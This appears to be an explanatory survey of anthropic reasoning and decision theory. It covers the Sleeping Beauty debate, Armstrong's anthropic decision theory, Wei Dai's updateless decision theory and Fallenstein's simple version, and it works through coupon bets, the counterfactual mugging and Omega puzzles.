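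Manfred thought that a probability describes what someone knows about an event. When Beauty assigns a probability to its being Monday, she is predicting what she would see if she went online or walked outside, and this prediction makes sense even if no one offers her a bet. He thought Armstrong's equivalence had nothing to do with anthropics. For example, if you tell two people different things about a coin and sell them a candy bar that they receive only after heads, you can always assign them values that make them pay the same price.

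Armstrong answered that his agents have the same values and the same information, and differ only in their decision theories. A halfer and a thirder can share everything they know without either changing her mind. Since both can reach the same decisions, he regarded the choice between SIA and SSA as a matter of taste.

He also doubted that anthropic predictions always have a clear meaning. Suppose someone makes ten copies of you and shows nine of them one thing and the tenth another. You might give yourself a 10% chance of seeing what the tenth sees, or 50% if you think identical copies aren't separate people. It's also unclear whether you have a 50% chance of dying if there are two copies of you that will soon merge. Manfred admitted that such cases can make the number of people a matter of definition, but said that "the internet says it's Monday" is a much clearer event. That seems a fair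 reply for Sleeping Beauty, because everyone knows how many times she wakes after tails.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defends SIA, also separates belief from betting. He imagines an EDT halfer who refuses an even bet on heads because her copy would lose too if the coin landed tails. She can still be 50% confident that she will see heads when she walks out of the room. When Carlsmith asks whether there is a multiverse, he wants to know what kind of world he lives in, and he thinks people often need some answer to that before they can decide how to bet.

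DiGiovanni adds that it would be strange to choose between SIA and SSA based on which works better with your decision theory, because you would have to change your beliefs about the coin whenever you became less sure of EDT or less altruistic. He also says that if your life consisted of a single decision, with no series of bets in which to lose money, you would still want some beliefs to base it on. In his view, the two rules disagree about the world, specifically about whether you were more likely to exist if there were more observers.

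Briggs found that scoring predictions for accuracy, rather than betting on them, still depends on the same choice of what to count. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, the penalty for a prediction is the square of its distance from the truth. If Beauty gives heads a probability of h, her penalty is (1 − h)² after heads and h² at each awakening after tails. Adding up the penalties for every awakening gives an expected total of (1/2)(1 − h)² + h², which is lowest at h = 1/3. Averaging the penalties within each experiment gives (1/2)(1 − h)² + (1/2)h², which is lowest at h = 1/2. Carlsmith anticipates a similar reply, that someone with a copy is "expecting for both", and leaves it open.

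Briggs found one argument for the thirder that needs neither bets nor a decision theory. In Technicolor Beauty, the colour of the paper is no evidence about the coin, yet seeing it moves the halfer from 1/2 to 1/3, while the thirder stays at 1/3. Beauty could get nearly the same effect without a friend or a die, by tossing her own coin ten times whenever she wakes. Two awakenings would produce the same sequence only about once in a thousand times, so almost any sequence she saw would lower the halfer's probability of heads to nearly 1/3.

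## How can an agent decide without anthropic probabilities?

Armstrong's paper on anthropic decision theory (ADT) contains what he called "the real results". He had already noted on the last page of the 2012 report that people can solve many anthropic problems without working out the anthropic probabilities or each copy's responsibility. In the ADT paper, he bases decisions only on things that halfers and thirders agree about: the ordinary probability of the coin toss, the agent's values, the fact that her copies are identical, and the standard rule of maximising expected utility.

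### Planning on Sunday

On Sunday there is only one Beauty, and nobody disputes that heads has a probability of 1/2. She knows that every time she wakes, she can buy the coupon that pays £1 on tails. Suppose all her winnings go to a cause she cares about. A plan to buy at price x is then worth 1 − 3x/2 to her, as it was to the halfer with total responsibility. She therefore wants her later selves to buy the coupon below £2/3 and refuse it above that price.

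Armstrong assumes that Beauty can hold herself to this plan. Under his principle of anthropic diachronic consistency, an agent can commit herself to a future decision if her future self will remember the commitment and have the same preferences. She might leave money with a third party, make a public promise or just resolve to be consistent. Beauty remembers Sunday whenever she wakes, so the commitment binds her on both days. She can't make a new commitment on Monday that binds her on Tuesday, because she will have forgotten it by then.

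In the incubator, nobody exists before the toss to make a commitment, so Armstrong uses a principle he calls irrelevant outside details, under which identical agents with the same options, consequences and probabilities should decide the same way, however they came to be there. To support it, he imagines giving Beauty an extra drug that erases her memories of Sunday, then offering to restore them, for a price, while she decides about the coupon. She has no reason to pay, because the memories are irrelevant to her decision. The people in the incubator are in the same position as this Beauty, so they should also buy the coupon below £2/3.

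### Values in place of a probability rule

An agent who wants the highest total welfare counts both copies' gains after tails and also buys below £2/3. An agent who wants the highest average welfare among the copies counts −x after heads and 1 − x after tails. Buying then has an expected value of 1/2 − x, so she buys below £1/2. The first agent bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but both use only the coin's probability of 1/2.

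The average also depends on whose welfare it includes. If she includes one stranger who exists however the coin lands, the average gain after tails is 2(1 − x)/3 and the average loss after heads is x/2, so she will pay up to 4/7 of a pound, or about 57p. With a hundred strangers she will pay up to about 66p. A halfer who adds one bystander to her reference class gives tails a probability of exactly 4/7, and this probability matches the maximum price in pounds for any number of strangers. Armstrong calls choosing a reference class and choosing whose welfare to average closely analogous problems.

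Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in the same way. The argument says that you are more likely to find yourself among the humans born so far if few more will ever be born, so you should expect extinction sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. He offers an agent who cares about average welfare a choice of two coupons. One pays £1 if some event saves humanity, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event of equal probability occurs. Suppose that probability is 1/2 and survival would make the total population ten times larger. If £1 shared among the smaller population is worth 1, the survival coupon is worth 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05. The other coupon is worth 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1) = 0.275, so she picks that one, as if she expected extinction. Her reason is that £1 adds less to average welfare when it is shared among more people.

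### Two kinds of selfishness

Armstrong at first thought that selfish copies would behave like agents who care about the average. Two readers then found an equally good argument for £2/3. Suppose the incubator can create two people, Jack and Roger, who are identical except for their names and don't know which name is theirs. After tails it creates both, and after heads it creates one of them at random. If Jack cares only about what happens to Jack, he places no value on a world that contains only Roger. But he might instead think that a world with one person exactly like him is a world in which he exists, whatever that person's name. Armstrong calls the first attitude physical selfishness and the second psychological selfishness.

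| World | Prior probability | Total welfare | Average welfare | Jack, physically selfish | Jack, psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| **Expected value of buying** | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| **Buys below** | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

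Selfish copies have different goals, since each wants the money for himself, so an earlier commitment can't bind them. Armstrong therefore adds a third principle, irrelevant inside details. If two problems have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities for each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both. This lets him treat the psychologically selfish agent like the one who cares about the average, and the physically selfish agent like the one who cares about the total, because halving every utility changes no decision. He expects causal decision theorists to object that the principle brings in EDT indirectly, and he answers that even they would want other people, including their own future copies, to follow it.

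In ordinary life the two kinds of selfishness coincide, because each person has one body and one continuous stream of memories. But a psychologically selfish person would happily use a teleporter that scans you, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original, while a physically selfish person might not. Armstrong concludes that "selfish" only partly describes someone's values, and that arguing about which version is the true one is pointless.

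One reader thought the £1/2 price was a mistake. Jack exists in every tails world but only half of the heads worlds, so if he learned his name he would want to pay up to £2/3, and so would Roger. The reader asked why someone who doesn't yet know his name should refuse the coupon at 55p, when he knows he will regret it whichever name he has. Armstrong replied that the paradox disappears if the two men keep treating their decisions as linked after they learn their names. The reader wasn't satisfied, because it is hard to see who benefits from the refusal.

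The distinction also complicates Armstrong's treatment of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who bets heavily on the larger of two possible universes. Armstrong assumes one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. He argues that a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, while an altruistic one, who adds up everybody's winnings, would accept odds of a trillion trillion to one. Those odds are reasonable given how many people would collect. But only a psychologically selfish philosopher would bet at even odds. By the reasoning in the table, a physically selfish one would bet on the larger universe as heavily as the altruist, because he is far less likely to exist in the smaller one.

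### Agents who aren't identical

The principles above apply only to exact copies. For other agents, Armstrong relies on self-confirming linkings. A linking between two agents' decisions is self-confirming if the agents' belief in it leads them to decisions that make it true.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose both players believe that they will choose alike. Both cooperate, as the EDT twins did, so the belief is true. If they instead believe that they will choose differently, each expects $1,001,000 for defecting and nothing for cooperating, so both defect and the belief is false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the non-anthropic probabilities.

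Armstrong's example is a version of the coupon bet in which each buyer has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour. The coupon is worth an extra 5p to a buyer who likes the colour. The buyers can safely assume that they will decide alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. At 69p this assumption isn't safe, because it would lead a buyer who likes the colour to accept and one who doesn't to refuse. If they drop the assumption and count only their own coupons, neither will pay more than 55p, so at 69p both refuse and their decisions match.

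Armstrong doesn't present this part of ADT as a complete theory of how people ought to act. Agents who differ may disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating, and he doesn't address how they would negotiate. He also leaves out cases where agents' decisions are probably but not certainly linked.

### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Armstrong derives ADT from commitments that people would want to make. Wei Dai had proposed a more general theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009. The theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai models an agent as a program that takes in all her memories and sensory data and returns a decision. Each possible world is a larger program that may run this one, perhaps several times. The agent considers how each possible output would affect all these worlds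 and picks the output with the highest expected utility.

The agent never explicitly updates on what she observes. If a world never gives her program the input she has received, and nothing in it depends on her output, that world turns out the same whatever she does. It therefore doesn't affect her choice, and she doesn't need to set its probability to zero. To show that this can reproduce ordinary learning, Dai describes an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as someone draws it, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Her best policy is to give red a probability equal to the share of red balls among those left, as someone who updates would.

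Updating and UDT give different results when a world the agent has ruled out still depends on her decision. In the counterfactual mugging, a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov, an imaginary and highly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts you would have paid after heads. Omega then tells you the coin landed heads. Someone who updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. A UDT agent pays, because paying after heads is worth 1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950 by the prior probabilities.

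Dai's original version chooses an output for one input at a time. This causes trouble if two copies of an agent see different numbers on their doors and win a prize only by giving different answers, because neither can settle her own answer without knowing the other's. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version that avoids this problem. Before receiving any input, the agent works out the expected utility of every complete rule for turning inputs into outputs. She picks the best rule and then applies it to whatever she sees.

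In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, Armstrong calls ADT "basically a piece of UDT" for anthropic problems, and says it needs fewer and more natural assumptions. For example, Beauty's Sunday plan is the best policy by the prior probabilities, so a UDT agent would follow it without needing either a commitment or the principle that extends the plan to the incubator.

### Fallenstein's simple version

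UDT leaves open how an agent should work out which worlds depend on her output. Fallenstein's *SUDT* avoids this by making the answer part of the problem. A problem in Simple Updateless Decision Theory (SUDT) consists of:

- a set of possible worlds w, each with a prior probability P(w)
- the situations in which someone has to decide, where a situation includes everything she sees and remembers
- the actions available in each situation
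- an outcome O(w, π) for each world w and each policy π, where a policy assigns one action to every situation
- a utility U for each outcome.

The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(O(w, π)),

where the sum runs over all the worlds.

Fallenstein applies this to a problem by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Omega makes a million copies of you and tosses a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads. If it lands heads, all the copies wake in green rooms. If it lands tails, one wakes in a green room and the other 999,999 wake in red ones. Omega asks everyone in a green room to choose "heads" or "tails". If the choice matches the coin, humanity has a good future. Otherwise, Omega destroys humanity.

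There are two worlds, with prior probabilities of 1/1000 and 999/1000. You only have to decide if you wake in a green room, so there are just two policies, saying "heads" and saying "tails". If a good future has utility 1 and destruction has utility 0, "heads" has expected utility 1/1000 and "tails" has 999/1000, so the better policy is to say "tails".

Someone who updates on seeing green walls will want to say "heads". A copy is certain to see green after heads but has only a one in a million chance of seeing it after tails, so the odds on heads rise to about 1,000 to 1. Halfers who count all the copies in their reference class agree with thirders here, because a million copies exist in either case. If she also assumes that the other copies in green rooms will answer as she does, she expects that saying "heads" will almost certainly save humanity. But if everyone reasons this way, humanity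 survives only one time in a thousand. Divided responsibility would instead lead her to say "tails", because after heads she would claim only a millionth of the credit.

Fallenstein accepts that the updated odds may accurately describe what the world is probably like, but not that she should use them to choose. Her argument uses the idea of "l-zombies" (logical zombies), possible conscious minds that never physically exist. If Omega can predict an l-zombie's choice without creating the l-zombie, that choice still affects the real world. An l-zombie that reasoned "I am conscious, so I exist" would ignore the world it was affecting. Real people reason in the same way as their l-zombie counterparts, so they can't make this inference without the l-zombies making it too. Fallenstein doesn't claim that l-zombies are likely to be a real category, and she thinks the case for SUDT is even stronger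 if every possible mind exists somewhere.

### When your choice affects whether you exist

Fallenstein's *The sin of updating when you can change whether you exist*, posted in February 2014, has an example in which updating leads to an absurd choice, whereas refusing to pay in the counterfactual mugging at least looks sensible. The original example involved torture, but Fallenstein agreed with a reader that a small loss would work equally well, so here the penalty is $1.

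You wake in the year 2100, and Omega hands you a button that costs $1 to press. Omega gives you the button in only two cases: humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise you would have woken without a button. Humanity's fate doesn't depend on you, so you should keep your dollar.

Suppose the two fates are equally likely and Omega's predictions are 99% accurate. If you are someone who presses, you get the button in 99% of the worlds where humanity flourished and 1% of those where it died out, so once you have the button, the probability that humanity flourished is 99%. If you are someone who doesn't press, that probability is 1%. If humanity's survival is worth L dollars to you, then after updating, pressing is worth 0.99L − 1 and not pressing is worth 0.01L. You therefore press if L is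 more than about $1.02, and seem to save humanity for a dollar. By the prior probabilities, pressing is worth L/2 − 0.50 and not pressing is worth L/2, so you don't press.

One reader thought that pressing the button was right for anyone who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a fortune in a closed box if it expects you not to take a second box. Another reader replied by asking what you should commit to before the story begins. Committing to take one box causes the predictor to fill it, whereas committing to press the button only changes when you will receive the button and lose a dollar.

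Fallenstein also considers a different reading of updating, in which you keep the prior probabilities but assign zero utility to every world where the version of you making the decision doesn't exist. When your policy can't affect whether you exist, this gives the same decisions as ordinary updating. Here it fails in the same way. Pressing is worth 0.495(L − 1) − 0.005 = 0.495L − 0.50, and not pressing is worth 0.005L, so you still press. You do so because pressing makes you exist mostly in worlds where humanity's fate turned out well, even though it can't change that fate.

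Giving worlds without you a utility of zero causes a further problem. Adding the same amount to every utility normally changes no decisions, but here adding a constant to the worlds that contain you could. Suppose Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button. You then press only if your world's utility is above zero, so the added constant could reverse your decision. Ordinary updating has nothing that corresponds to the utility of not existing. Fallenstein found no general way of updating that avoided these problems, and recommended SUDT instead.

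A commenter asked whether an agent might care about worlds without her, but less than about her own. In a counterfactual mugging that costs $100 and pays $101, she would refuse if she gave the other world 2% less weight. With the usual $10,000 prize, she would pay as long as she gave it more than 1% of full weight. This compromise doesn't solve the button problem. If c is the weight she gives to worlds without her, pressing beats not pressing by 0.49L(1 − c) − 0.50. When L is a million dollars, she still presses even if c is 99.999%.

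The commenter's other suggestion works better. The agent's concern for other people could stay updateless while her concern for herself changes with what she observes. Humanity's survival would then count fully whether or not she held the button, and she would keep her dollar.

### Has the puzzle only moved into values?

In *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, Dai acknowledges that leaving out the probabilities has a drawback, because UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". He imagines that physicists can spend $1 on an experiment to find out which of two theories is true, or save the dollar and assume the theory with a trillion times as many observers. If they assume wrongly, a power plant explodes and kills someone. Since people in the larger universe make the same choice a trillion times as often, skipping the experiment saves a trillion people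 $1 each for every person it kills. The physicists then face the ethical question of how to weigh many tiny benefits against one death.

Some readers disliked the connection. One said he didn't care what happened in worlds incompatible with his observations, so he might as well have updated. Someone replied that if he expected to face counterfactual muggings, he would want his future self to care about those worlds, because that would make him better off now.

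A commenter on the *SUDT* post made the same point against Fallenstein. A person who cares only about the world she is in will refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, while one who cares about all the worlds equally will pay. So the commenter thought SUDT doesn't solve the problem unless it includes a rule for selecting utility functions, perhaps one that rules out selfish preferences.

Fallenstein answered that values are part of the problem's definition and that a decision theory shouldn't constrain them, so even someone who prefers humanity's destruction should choose on that basis. SUDT still makes a difference when values are the same. In the green room, a completely unselfish person says "heads" if they update and "tails" if they follow SUDT. Fallenstein admitted, though, that people can redescribe updating as a preference about worlds in which they don't exist, and that the posts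 hadn't fully dealt with this. Fallenstein personally rejected such a preference, partly because an l-zombie Fallenstein who could affect the real world would still care what happened there.

This defence works well when the agent's values are clear. If the coupon winnings all go to a charity that benefits equally from every pound, ADT, UDT and SUDT all give a price of £2/3, and a halfer and a thirder have nothing left to argue about. The defence is weaker for selfish people. Someone in the incubator who wants money only for herself has to decide whether an identical person in another possible world counts as her, and her answer determines whether she pays the thirder's price or the halfer's. Most people have never needed a view on that, so telling them to consult their values may not help.

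A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests that updating on your own existence may be right for people with indexical values, which are values that refer to "me" or "here". But agents who could rewrite themselves, the commenter argues, would soon commit to a fixed prior and stop updating this way. The commenter finds it strange that so few agents would ever update this way if doing so is correct.
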